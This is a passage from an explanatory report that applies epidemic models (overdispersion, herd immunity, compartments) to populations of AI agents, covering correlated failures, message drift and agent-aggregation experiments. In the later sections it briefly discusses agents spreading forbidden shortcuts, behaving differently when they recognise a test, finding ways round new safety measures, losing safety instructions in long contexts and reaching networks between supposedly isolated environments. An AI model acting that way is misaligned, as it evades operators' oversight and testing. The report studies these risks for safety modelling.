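A deterministic model with R = 2 predicts an outbreak every time and gives the same curve for every row. Its predicted number of cases after several generations is correct on average, but when k is 0.1, that average combines many introductions that die out with a few outbreaks about nine times as large as predicted. A health agency that saw one of these large outbreaks might overestimate how fast the disease was spreading.

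The number of introductions needed for an outbreak also depends strongly on k. At k = 0.1, six separate introductions give about a 50% chance of an outbreak, and 40 give a 99% chance. In the example town with ten initial cases, the chance that every chain dies out rises from about 0.1% at k = 1 to 31% at k = 0.1.

In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) worked backwards from outbreak sizes to estimate k. By late February 2020, some countries had imported COVID-19 cases but seen little local spread, while others had large outbreaks. The team compared the numbers of imported and local cases in each affected country with a branching process, a model in which every case independently causes a random number of new ones. With R0 set at 2.5, the best estimate of k was 0.1, with a plausible range of 0.05 to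 0.2. At that best estimate, about 10% of cases would cause 80% of transmission.

### Once many people are infected

Luck matters less as the number of cases grows. If I people are infected, the number they infect in the next generation has a standard deviation, relative to its average, of

√((1/R + 1/k)/I).

With R = 2 and k = 0.1, the standard deviation of the next generation's size is about 320% of its mean for one case, 32% for 100 cases and 3% for 10,000. The law of large numbers still applies, but it takes 21 times as many cases to make the next generation as predictable as it would be if everyone transmitted the disease equally.

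Variation in infectiousness also leaves the average curve unchanged if it is unrelated to who catches the disease. Each new group of patients then contains the same mix of people who infect nobody and people who infect many, both at the start of the epidemic and at its peak. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, note that this kind of variation does not affect the final size of the epidemic either. As the earlier two-group example showed, unequal contact rates change both the average curve and the final size, because they also affect who catches the disease.

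Modellers can therefore simulate the first cases individually and switch to deterministic equations once there are enough cases. The random phase determines whether an outbreak occurs and when it reaches the switching point, and the equations produce the rest of the curve. If they switch at 40 cases with R = 2 and k = 0.1, the chance of later extinction is only 1%, but the size of the next generation still varies by about 50%. Waiting until there are 1,000 cases reduces that variation to about 10%. The switch must also come before many people are immune, so a small town may have no good time to switch.

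Even in a large epidemic, the benefit of some policies depends on k, so a model that contains only the average R cannot capture it. One such policy is backward tracing, which means looking for the person who infected a patient, rather than the people the patient infected (forward tracing). Someone who infected 20 people is 20 times as likely to be found by backward tracing as someone who infected one. With R = 2, the source of a randomly chosen case has infected an average of 1 + R + R/k people, which is 3 if everyone is equally infectious and 23 if k is 0.1. Wegehaupt and colleagues cite a modelling study in which cases found by backward tracing caused 3 to 10 times as many infections as those found by forward tracing.

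### Problems with the tracing data

If tracers miss each infection independently with the same probability, the estimate of R falls but k stays the same, because everyone's expected count shrinks by the same factor. The average of 0.88 in McKee and colleagues' data is probably low partly because tracers missed infections, since COVID-19 was spreading around the world at the time. Control measures would also have lowered the average.

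Uneven gaps in contact tracing bias the estimate of k. The estimate is too high if tracers miss a whole nightclub outbreak, and too low if they record patients they never followed up as having infected nobody. McKee and colleagues left out patients when they could not tell whether the patient had infected nobody or had never been followed up, and they warn that tracing is easier in households than at large social gatherings. Their data come mostly from two countries, with 36% of patients from China and 35% from India.

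Control measures may change k too, but the evidence conflicts. Wegehaupt and colleagues report that k rose from 0.14 to 0.77 after restrictions in Tianjin, while it fell in every age group in New Zealand. An estimate from one place and month may therefore be a poor guide to another.

It is also hard to tell whether unusual people or unusual occasions cause superspreading. In a study from Hunan, also in Wegehaupt and colleagues' review, k was 0.72 for household contacts but 0.14 for contacts in the wider community. Among symptomatic adults with a known number of contacts, McKee and colleagues found that 5 of the 19 with more than 100 contacts had infected more than five people, compared with none of the 52 with ten or fewer contacts. The people with many contacts had more opportunities to infect others, so they were not necessarily more infectious.

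Location alone can make transmission uneven. *Emerging dynamics from high-resolution spatial numerical epidemics* simulated an epidemic among biologically identical people. The number of cases each person caused still became uneven because of where people were, and k changed during the epidemic. Estimates of k made at different stages of an outbreak might therefore differ even if the disease and the population stayed the same.

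The cause of superspreading matters for grouping because a modeller can give superspreaders their own compartment only if something identifies them in advance. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz report that the people behind the SARS superspreading events shared no obvious identifying traits. If superspreading depends on who happens to attend a crowded choir practice while infectious, dividing the population by age or occupation will not capture it. Drawing the number of people each person infects from a distribution with a small k will still give a realistic estimate of the chance of an outbreak.

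### The dispute over herd immunity

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of the population that must be immune for cases to decline without precautions. If everyone is alike, it is 1 − 1/R0, or 60% when R0 is 2.5. In 2020, researchers disagreed about how much differences between people reduced this figure for COVID-19. The answer affected estimates of how many more people would fall ill if governments lifted restrictions.

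*A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) divided a population into six age groups and three levels of social activity. Half the people in each age group had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half as many, and a quarter had twice as many. The researchers simulated an epidemic under restrictions, which they adjusted until the epidemic infected just enough people to prevent a second one after contacts returned to normal. With an R0 of 2.5, the share of people infected was 56% with age groups alone, 46% with activity levels alone and 43% with both.

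The threshold fell because, as in the two-group example, infection immunised the most active people first. In the version with both features, 78% of highly active teenagers caught the disease, compared with 15% of the least active people aged 60 and over. The threshold for random vaccination stayed at 60%. Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and describe 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate.

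Others argued for a much lower herd immunity threshold. In *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2* (2022, first circulated as a preprint in 2020), Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues let susceptibility or exposure vary continuously and inferred the amount of variation from the epidemic's course. The opinion article *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* cited one model of this general kind that put the threshold at around 10–20%, and another that put it at 10–25% for an R0 of 3.

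Tkachenko and colleagues give a formula that shows why the estimates differ so much. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, the threshold is

1 − (1/R0)^(1/λ).

Early in an epidemic, the reproduction number falls by about λ% for each 1% of the population infected, where λ is called the immunity factor. If everyone is alike, λ is 1. If only susceptibility varies, λ is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. If infectiousness also varies in proportion to susceptibility, as it would if both depended on a person's number of contacts, λ is 1 + 2CV².

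The same model gives the share of people who would eventually catch the disease in an epidemic without precautions. This share is higher than the threshold because people who are already infected when cases start to fall still infect others. The table assumes that R0 is 2.5 and that people differ only in susceptibility.

| Immunity factor λ | Herd-immunity threshold | Share ever infected without precautions |
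|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 89% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 35% |

A small k does not by itself imply a large λ, because k measures how unevenly people transmit the disease, while λ depends mainly on how unevenly they catch it. The two are related if people who catch the disease while socially active are still active when they become infectious a few days later. But those people may stay home the following month, while others start going out more. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore argue that λ is high during a fast first wave and falls as people's habits change.

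Hospital and death data for New York and Chicago gave an estimated λ of between 4 and 5 during the first wave. Surveys and measurements of people's contacts gave a long-term estimate of about 2. If these estimates are right, New York could have reached a temporary threshold in mid-2020 without lasting herd immunity. The model predicted that New York would have no second wave before September even if all precautions ended. None occurred, but this was a weak test because many precautions remained in place. Both cities had second waves late that autumn.

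The estimate of 4 to 5 is also uncertain because people became more careful as cases rose, which reduces transmission much as immunity does. Correcting for changes in travel recorded by Google lowered the estimate only to 4.1, but travel data do not show whether people wore masks or kept their distance.

The Brazilian city of Manaus was a harder test because the virus spread there with relatively little restraint. In *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon*, Buss, Prete and colleagues (2020) tested stored blood donations for antibodies and estimated that between 44% and 66% of the population had caught the virus by July 2020 and 76% by October. With an R0 of 2.5 to 3, a model in which everyone is alike predicts 89–94%. Differences between people would lower the figure, but precautions could also explain the gap.

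These figures are difficult to reconcile with a threshold of 10–20%. With a λ of 4, about 35% would catch the disease at an R0 of 2.5, or 40% at an R0 of 3, even without precautions. With a λ of 2, 60–67% would catch it, which is much closer to the figures. The October estimate is less certain than the others because only 26% of donors tested positive that month, and Buss and colleagues had to correct for antibodies that had faded since infection. But the estimate for June, before antibodies had faded much, was already 52%.

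A second wave began in Manaus in November 2020 and killed more people than the first. Wei, Musa and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2*, note that the second wave coincided with the arrival of Gamma, a more transmissible variant. They also cite a study of 238 repeat blood donors, of whom between 3% and 14% had probably caught the virus twice by March 2021. In their own model, 30% of the city caught the virus in the first wave and 40% in the second, so the city never reached the classical threshold in 2020. A first wave of 30% would fit a high λ, but it is hard to reconcile with the antibody results for June.

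The second wave showed that the threshold formulas were a poor basis for predicting that a city was safe. It does not refute the formulas themselves, because they assume an unchanging virus and lasting immunity. Gomes and colleagues maintain that their estimates change little whether they fit one wave or two, and that their projections are compatible with what happened later.

A good fit to the data may not show which model is right. *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling of infectious diseases* compared a model in which people differed in age and number of contacts with a much simpler one in which some people were immune from the start and the rest were alike. With suitable parameters, the two produced curves too similar to distinguish in practice. Yet in the first model, vaccinating the people with the most contacts would prevent more infections than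 vaccinating people at random, while in the second it would not matter which susceptible people were vaccinated.

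## Which assumptions of epidemic grouping AI agents meet

AI agents can suit grouping better than people do in one respect, because two copies of a model with the same instructions and empty memories are more alike than any two people. Epidemiologists have to separate people by age, household and number of contacts, but a company running 100,000 such copies knows that they all follow the same rule. Agents fit other epidemiological assumptions less well, because copies can all fail at once, the text they exchange changes as it spreads, and they can remember, open new channels and adjust their behaviour. Most of these problems have standard fixes, but each fix needs data that may be hard to get.

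### Identical copies and different prompts

A language model's output is partly random, so copies may answer the same prompt differently, but their answers are draws from one distribution, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) points out. Copies with the same prompt, tools and history therefore change state with the same probabilities. If they also mix evenly and their random outputs are independent, a model that tracks only the number of copies in each state is exact, as the stochastic SIR model is for an evenly mixed town.

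People who build simulated societies usually want variety, so they give each agent a persona, a short description of someone's age, job or opinions. Personas seem to add less variety than their number suggests. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), 1,200 agents with 24 personas judged the mood of city photographs. Agents with the same persona agreed strongly, and the whole population missed much of the fine variation found among human judges. Adding detail to the personas may not help much either, since *More Is Not More* (2026) found that the gain in diversity levels off early. A modeller might therefore be able to replace the 1,200 agents with 24 groups or fewer.

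A grouped model could reproduce a population of AI agents perfectly and still be wrong about the people those agents are supposed to represent. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), personas based on human survey answers raised the agents' diversity before a discussion from about 7.5 to 27.7, compared with about 19 for people. Even so, people came to agree more about what to do during the discussions, while the agents came to agree more about which considerations mattered.

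Copies of the same model can also differ in their tools and memory. An agent that can make payments poses different risks from one that can only read documents. The standard solution is to add groups. The information needed to define them is often easy to find, because operators keep records of each agent's model, prompt and permissions. Three models, ten prompts and four sets of permissions give at most 120 groups. But if only five agents have administrator rights, their group is too small for averages to be reliable, and a modeller should simulate them individually.

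Operators can test a grouping directly, which epidemiologists can't do with people. They can save two agents' prompts, memories and files, send both agents the same message many times, and compare the responses. The test takes many more trials when the behaviour is rare. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 1% chance of an unsafe response from a 2% chance takes about 2,300 trials per agent, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 235,000.

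### Copies that fail together

The likeness that makes copies easy to group can also make them fail together. Suppose each of N agents fails with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together). One agent's outcome has variance p(1 − p), and two agents' outcomes have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the share that fails adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N²:

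[N × p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × ρp(1 − p)] / N² = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Only the term with N in it vanishes as the population grows. The table gives the standard deviation of the failing share, in percentage points, when p is 1%.

| Correlation ρ | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between agents' failures, the share of a million agents that fails is as unpredictable as the share of ten independent ones. The average is still 1%, but the standard deviation is three times that, so usually few agents fail, and occasionally a great many do. A model that predicts only averages would look correct and miss this variation. Kurtz's theorem on large populations does not apply here, because it assumes that individual events are independent once the current counts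 are known.

Measured correlations between copies are far above 0.1. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 tasks to pairs of agents that ran the same model, with one agent handing its work to the other. The agents failed 39% and 37% of the tasks. Both failed on 36% of the tasks, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent, which gives a correlation of 0.92. Some of this could come from the first agent passing on bad work, but the researchers also found strongly associated failures between agents that never saw each other's output.

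Using different models reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. In the same experiment, the correlation was still 0.82 when one agent ran a model from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used readings of 15 models' internal activity to test their judgments of whether statements were true. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families. Different models also often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they did so 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below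 the best single model's 91%.

Using better models does not make agents' errors independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) asked copies of several models to infer which signalling convention each player was using in the card game Hanabi. When the models had evidence to go on, the error rate fell from 32% for the weakest model to 11% for the strongest. The chance that three copies all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Most of the strongest model's errors were ones that every copy made.

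People's errors are correlated too, since some questions are hard for everyone. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people were all wrong about the same item 2.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent when they judged emotions or forecast events, and 39 times as often when they labelled images. But the correlation seems weaker than among models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) rearranged the variance formula to show that a panel of N judges with average correlation ρ is worth N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent judges. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 judges. Human panels were worth roughly four to six, though Kohli estimated this from pooled answers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models and cites a range of 0.1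 to 0.3 for people.

These figures all come from agents given the same question, but a deployed population usually works on many different ones. Suppose a million agents are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, with a correlation of 0.9 between agents on the same task and none between the rest. One in 1,000 random pairs of agents shares a task, so the average correlation is 0.0009, and the standard deviation of the failing share is 0.3 percentage points. That is thirty times the figure for independent agents but may be acceptable for predicting a total. The danger is something that reaches all the agents at once, such as a software update or a widely shared message. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that agents built on different models can still fail together if they rely on the same corrupted search index or faulty data feed.

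The standard way to account for a common cause is to add a shared random shock. The modeller first draws at random whether the common cause occurs, then runs the grouped model with the probabilities that apply in that case. If the model includes every common cause, the agents are independent once the draw is known. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple version in which all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. If each agent's probability of failure, p, is 1% and ρ is 0.1, all the agents fail together once in 1,000 occasions.

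The correlation alone does not determine how often such disasters happen. If each occasion instead has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution with the same average and ρ, more than half of a large population fails only about once in 20,000 occasions. Both models give the same standard deviation, but the earlier one makes mass failure 20 times as likely. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that correlations between pairs cannot in general determine how often a whole group fails. In Chen's data, 67 language models all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems. To estimate the risk of mass failure, a modeller needs trials in which many agents face the same trigger, as well as an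 estimate of how often that trigger occurs and how long it lasts.

### What counts as infected

An SIR model assumes that people pass on the same disease they caught, but an AI agent that receives a false claim or a harmful instruction may pass on a shorter, milder or more persuasive version. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts down chains of 50 language-model agents, which had to rephrase each text, continue it or write something inspired by it. The texts tended to drift towards typical forms, especially when the instructions were loose, and this tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length. These results come from 2024 models, and the amount of drift also depends on the exact wording of the task. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to relay a message as accurately as possible may make the message artificially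 stable.

A single infected state works if every version of the message has the same chance of persuading the next agent and of turning into each other version. Suppose instead that a strong version persuades an average of three agents and a mild one persuades an average of half an agent. Only 30% of the agents persuaded by the strong version pass it on unchanged. The rest pass on the mild version, which never becomes strong. An experimenter who gave one agent the strong version and counted the agents it persuaded would estimate a reproduction number of 3 and expect rapid spread. But each agent with the strong version passes that version to an average of only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 agents who will pass it on unchanged, so the chain dies out after reaching an average of 52 agents, including the first.

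Epidemiologists give each variant of a virus its own infected compartment, and a modeller could do the same with versions of a message. The modeller would need to measure how persuasive each version is and how often it changes into the others. If texts settle quickly into a few typical forms, as the telephone experiments suggest they can, a few compartments may be enough. Designers can also limit the number of versions by having agents fill in a fixed structure when they hand over work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that free text gives agents more ways to express an error than a fixed structure does.

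Another option is to divide a continuous quantity at a threshold. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) does this in an SIR model of AI-generated text contaminating the data used to train other models. It counts a data collection as infected once the share of AI-generated text is high enough to reduce quality. The definition is clear, but it treats a collection just over the threshold the same as one that is almost entirely AI-generated. The approach works best when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an agent ran a forbidden command.

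### What agents remember

The SIR model assumes that only a person's current state matters. Epidemiologists get around this simply by splitting the illness into stages, so that a person's stage reflects how long they have been ill. In the example town, splitting the five-day illness into five stages averaging one day each cuts the share of patients who recover within a day from 18% to 0.4%, and the share still infectious after ten days from 14% to 3%.

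Two agents with the same prompt and current task may behave differently because one has been working for longer. An agent's context is the text its model takes into account at once, including its instructions and what it has done so far. Its length is limited, and Li and colleagues describe how software that summarises a full context can drop a safety instruction, such as a requirement to ask before acting. They also cite evidence that models' rates of refusing requests shifted by 30–70% once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

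For this kind of memory, a few extra states may be enough, such as "short context", "long context" and "safety instruction lost". A modeller would need logs of context length and of what each summary left out. Memory of particular messages is much harder to represent. If there are ten kinds of message and the last three all affect what an agent does next, the model needs 1,000 states, or 10 billion if the last ten do. Agents that write notes to themselves may act on something they read weeks ago.

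Operators can, however, read everything in an agent's context and notes, while nobody can read a patient's full immune history. They can also clear an agent's memory before each task, which makes the assumption nearly true by design.

### Changing contacts and populations

Operators often know their agents' contacts better than epidemiologists know people's, because a log of messages is more reliable than a patient's recollection of last week. But the log covers only the channels the operator knows about. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) showed that software which runs agents in supposedly separate test environments can leave a working network path between them.

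Some epidemic models allow contacts to change, but the earlier example assumed that people swap their lasting contacts at random. An agent may open a channel because it needs something that another agent has, so new links could lead disproportionately to agents with useful information or permissions. A modeller would need to know how often agents create links and which agents they choose.

Agents can also start other agents. If an affected agent on average persuades 0.8 existing agents and starts 0.3 new ones that inherit its context, the reproduction number is 1.1 and the behaviour can spread. A modeller who counted only the persuaded agents would get 0.8 and predict that the behaviour dies out. Compartmental models can include new agents as births, provided the modeller knows how often they are started and what they inherit.

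In an open population, it may be hard to predict who will take part. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*, using records of people, not AI agents, discussing events on Chinese social media. Their simulator predicts how many people will post at each step, chooses who they are and has a language model write the posts. When the researchers supplied the actual sequence of participants instead, the error in the predicted mix of opinions fell by about 35%. This gap understates the difficulty, because the simulator chose participants from a pool built from records of the same event, which already contained information about who would join in. When it chose from a general pool of about 16,000 users, the error was about 50% higher.

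Even so, the simulator with the general pool did about as well on average as an earlier method that was given exactly who would post and when. Identifying the right kinds of participants may therefore be enough to predict overall opinion, but it would not be enough to predict an event that depends on one particular agent joining.

### Behaviour that responds

People change their behaviour during an epidemic, and modellers can represent this by making transmission depend on the number of cases. A simple version is

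β = β₀/(1 + I/c),

where β₀ is the normal transmission rate, I is the share infected and c is the share at which transmission halves. With an R0 of 2 and c at 1%, cases stop growing when about 1% of the town is infected. Without the response, the peak is about 15%. The repair adds only one parameter, but estimating it requires data from periods with few cases and periods with many.

AI agents also take account of what they learn about others. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models playing coordination games gave different reasons for their choices depending on whether they had learned that their partner was a copy of themselves or a person. This is only weak evidence about behaviour, because the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its choice.

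Whether the response slows or speeds up the spread matters more than whether agents respond at all. People usually become more careful as cases rise, which slows an epidemic. Agents might instead treat a forbidden shortcut as normal once they see many others using it. Suppose the reproduction number is 0.8 when almost no agents use the shortcut and rises in proportion to 1 + I/c, again with c at 1%. Small outbreaks then die out on average, but the reproduction number reaches 1 when 0.25% of agents are affected, or 2,500 in a population of a million. Above that level the behaviour spreads. Tests that start with a few affected agents would show only the range in which the behaviour dies out, so developers would also need tests that start with a much larger share affected.

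A feedback term does not help if agents behave differently because they recognise a test. All the data would then come from their behaviour under test, and the modeller could not learn how they behave elsewhere by adding parameters or groups to the model. The modeller would need observations from real use, or a test that the agents cannot distinguish from it. Similarly, if agents may respond to a new safety measure by finding a way round it, the modeller cannot tell how well it will work from data collected before its introduction.

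## Experiments that replace LLM agents with averages or representatives

Researchers have tried several ways of running a large population of LLM agents without querying a language model for every decision. Some query the model once for each type of agent, or replace it with a fitted formula. Others give all agents one summary of the population, or query a sample of agents and copy their answers to similar ones. These methods can work well for opinion shares and economic averages, especially when all agents respond to the same information, but the experiments provide almost no evidence about rare interactions.

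Measuring the aggregation error requires a full simulation of the same LLM agents. Many of the experiments instead compare the simplified simulation with data about people, so the difference they measure combines the aggregation error with the language model's mistakes about human behaviour.

### One probability for each type of person

*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of COVID-19 and employment among 8.4 million agents representing the residents of New York City. Each agent decided whether to isolate at home and whether to work. The researchers sorted the agents into archetypes, one for each combination of the attributes in the prompt, such as gender, age band, income band and area. They asked GPT-3.5 each question several times per archetype and used the share of yes answers as the probability that an agent of that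 archetype would decide yes. The simulation then drew each agent's decision separately at random, using that probability. One weekly decision for the whole city took 400 queries.

Members of an archetype would have received identical prompts anyway, so grouping their answers adds no error if the estimated probability is right. It may not be right with only a few queries, since three queries can only give a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true probability of some behaviour is 1%, about 97% of archetypes will get an estimate of zero and nearly all the others will get one third. The city's total may still be roughly right, but the behaviour will be concentrated in a few kinds of people. The independent draws also rule out the correlated failures described in the previous section.

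Chopra and colleagues compared the simulated changes in employment with official figures and found a positive correlation in three of the city's five boroughs. They also fitted three versions of the simulation to past data and used them to forecast infections and unemployment.

| Agents | Number simulated | Squared error, unemployment | Squared error, infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 25 | 95 |
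| Fixed rules, no language model | 8.4 million | 41 | 2,915 |
| One query per agent | 300 | 57 | 4,312 |

The archetypes did best, but the last row doesn't show that querying archetypes is better than querying every agent individually. Chopra and colleagues allowed 300 queries per step, so they could query only 300 agents individually and scaled up the results to the whole city. The small population could be the only reason those forecasts were poor. Nobody queried all 8.4 million agents individually, so the aggregation error of the archetypes is unknown.

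### A shared summary of the population

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a mean-field model in which a paragraph of text replaces the population average. The simulator alternates between two language models. The first writes posts for the next few agents, based on each agent's profile and the current summary of public opinion. The second reads the posts and rewrites the summary for the agents after them. In the opening steps, the summary is based on real posts. The method reduces how much each agent has to read, but every agent still needs a call to a language model.

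Mi and colleagues tested the simulator on discussions from the Chinese social network Weibo. They used another language model to classify real and simulated posts by mood, stance and similar features, then compared the share of posts in each category using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 0.51 for their fine-tuned system and 0.97 for agents that saw only their own profile and the topic. Agents that saw a few recent posts instead of a summary did worse than those that saw no posts, with a divergence of 1.28.

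The summary did not include events from outside the simulation. One such event, in a rumour about the athlete Liu Xiang, was a burst of reposts without comment that misled many readers. Mi and colleagues reproduced the turning points better when they inserted such events themselves. They also found that small early deviations could add up over long runs.

In *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) explain one way this can happen. Suppose 60% of people hold the majority view, but 61% of the next posters express it because they lean slightly towards the majority. If the summary understates the posters' share by no more than 0.2 percentage points, the majority grows by at least 0.8 points per step on average. Without outside news, it keeps growing, and reversals of opinion become rare. Text is also imprecise, so agents may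 interpret it differently. For example, "The crowd is cooling down" does not specify how many people are neutral.

Their system, M²Sim, keeps the text but also explicitly tracks the share of the population in each opinion state. A separate model, trained on real events, updates these shares and assigns a state to each agent who is about to post. The opinion states are similar to the compartments of an epidemic model. The table gives the KL divergence from real discussions.

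| Test | Text summary only (MF-LLM) | Text and explicit shares (M²Sim) |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Full-length runs | 1.249 | 0.309 |
| Events in which opinion reversed | 1.643 | 0.543 |

The explicit shares made little difference in short runs but a large difference in long runs. Part of the gain came from training the new model to stay accurate over several steps of its own predictions. Without that training, the divergence in full-length runs rose to 0.877. M²Sim may therefore depend on data from past events similar to the one being simulated, which a developer is unlikely to have for a new kind of AI agent.

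A summary's wording can also change what the population does. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 17 agents on a circle repeatedly chose to move forward, stay or move back after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents given a short numerical summary ended up close together in all 12 runs in which their choices could bring them together, while those given a histogram never did. At the stronger of two settings for how far a choice moved them, Claude agents ended up close together in every run with histograms and in none with the summary.

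The summary contained less information than the histograms, but this does not fully explain the difference in GPT's responses. Ezaki and colleagues also showed GPT the same positions in two histograms that differed only in how they labelled the bins. On average, the relabelling shifted 29% of the probability from one action to another, compared with 9% when they repeated the same description. Replacing agents' messages with a summary may therefore change the behaviour that designers meant to approximate. Designers need to test the summary against the original messages in a population of interacting agents, because a small change in individual responses can fade or build up.

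### A formula in place of the language model

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) runs the simulation without a language model. Itkin first queries a language model about a range of situations that agents might face, then fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to the answers. This formula determines every decision in the simulated population. Because it takes almost no computation, a laptop can run it for a population of any size.

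The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household is an LLM agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin rebuilt the market, collected several thousand household decisions from a DeepSeek model, and fitted one six-parameter formula to each kind of decision. Collecting 3,000 decisions cost $0.44. The error fell as the number of decisions rose to about 2,000, but formulas with fewer than four inputs stayed inaccurate regardless of the number of decisions.

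Before using an economic pattern to test surrogates, Itkin checked whether the pattern depended on the agents' behaviour. The original EconAgent study reported a correlation of −0.92 between unemployment and output. When Itkin made households decide by coin toss whether to work, the correlation was −0.998, because the simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. Reproducing this pattern is therefore not evidence that a surrogate captures the agents' behaviour.

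The relation between unemployment and wage inflation was more informative, because coin tosses do not produce it automatically. EconAgent's published correlation was −0.62. The formula fitted to DeepSeek's answers gave −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when the prompt asked it to reason first. Other models given the reasoning prompt produced values as low as −0.84. A fitted formula therefore represents one model with one prompt, and researchers must refit it if they change either.

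### When errors average out

Itkin argues that the accuracy of a one-average model depends mainly on what each agent sees. In the simplest case, everyone sees the same figure, such as the inflation rate. Let x be some quantity for one agent, such as its spending, and let g be the population average. If each agent follows the rule

next x = ax + f(g) + noise,

then averaging over N agents gives

next g = ag + f(g) + average noise.

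The term f(g) is the same for every agent, so averaging does not change it, whatever the shape of f. The only error comes from the noise. If each agent's noise is independent and has standard deviation σ, the average over N agents has noise with standard deviation σ/√N. The same square-root rule applies to random case counts in an epidemic.

The result changes when agents belong to communities that see different figures. Suppose each community's figure is off by a random amount that moves its members' average response by about 5 points. Adding members to a community doesn't reduce this error because they all share it. The overall error depends only on the number of communities, B, and is about 5/√B points. With 25 communities it stays near 1 point, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. To fix this, the model has to track each community's average, as with epidemics in separate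 towns.

A social network's recommendation system can therefore determine whether grouping works. OASIS, the million-agent social network, can show every agent the same list of popular posts or choose posts that match each agent's interests. Itkin fitted a formula to 800 DeepSeek decisions and tried both kinds of feed. In large populations, the error of the one-average model almost vanished when everyone saw the same list, but it levelled off when each community had its own feed.

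Agents that see only their neighbours are harder to average, because each hears from only a few others, however large the population is. In Smallville, a well-known simulation of 25 LLM agents, an invitation to a party reached 13 of them by word of mouth. In Itkin's fitted version, it reached about 11 when agents had around six acquaintances each, 7 when they had four, 19 when they had ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone. The fitted rule was the same each time, so the differences came from the network.

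This may also explain why archetypes suit the New York simulation. Its agents based their decisions on their attributes and local case numbers, but infections passed between individual contacts. Itkin found that replacing such a contact network with even mixing overestimated the epidemic's peak, mainly because it ignored clustering. Grouping only the decisions avoids this error because it keeps the individual contacts.

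### When private errors leave a bias

Agents' private errors cancel out in a large population, as Itkin expected, if the agents' responses are linear, but many responses level off. Suppose an agent works with probability 90% when it reads an economic signal correctly, 94% when it reads the signal as somewhat too high, and 78% when it reads it as too low by the same amount. If half the agents err in each direction, 86% work on average. A model that applies the response to the average signal predicts 90%, and the four-point gap remains however large the population is.

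For small errors, this bias is approximately

b = ½ f″(g)s²,

where f″ measures how sharply the response curves at g and s is the standard deviation of agents' errors in reading the signal. The rest of the difference is random and equals about √(v/N), where v is the variance that these errors cause in one agent's response. The random part shrinks to the size of the bias when

N* = v/b².

Beyond this size, a larger population barely improves the one-average model.

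The two formulas fitted to DeepSeek's EconAgent decisions gave very different values. For spending, where the response was nearly straight, N* was about 25,000. For work, where it levelled off strongly, N* was only about 29 and the bias was 1.8 percentage points. In simulations of 100 to 3,200 agents, the error for spending kept falling, while the error for work was already flat at 1.8 points. (Estimating N* from the simulated errors instead of the formula gave about 140 for work, so these values are rough.)

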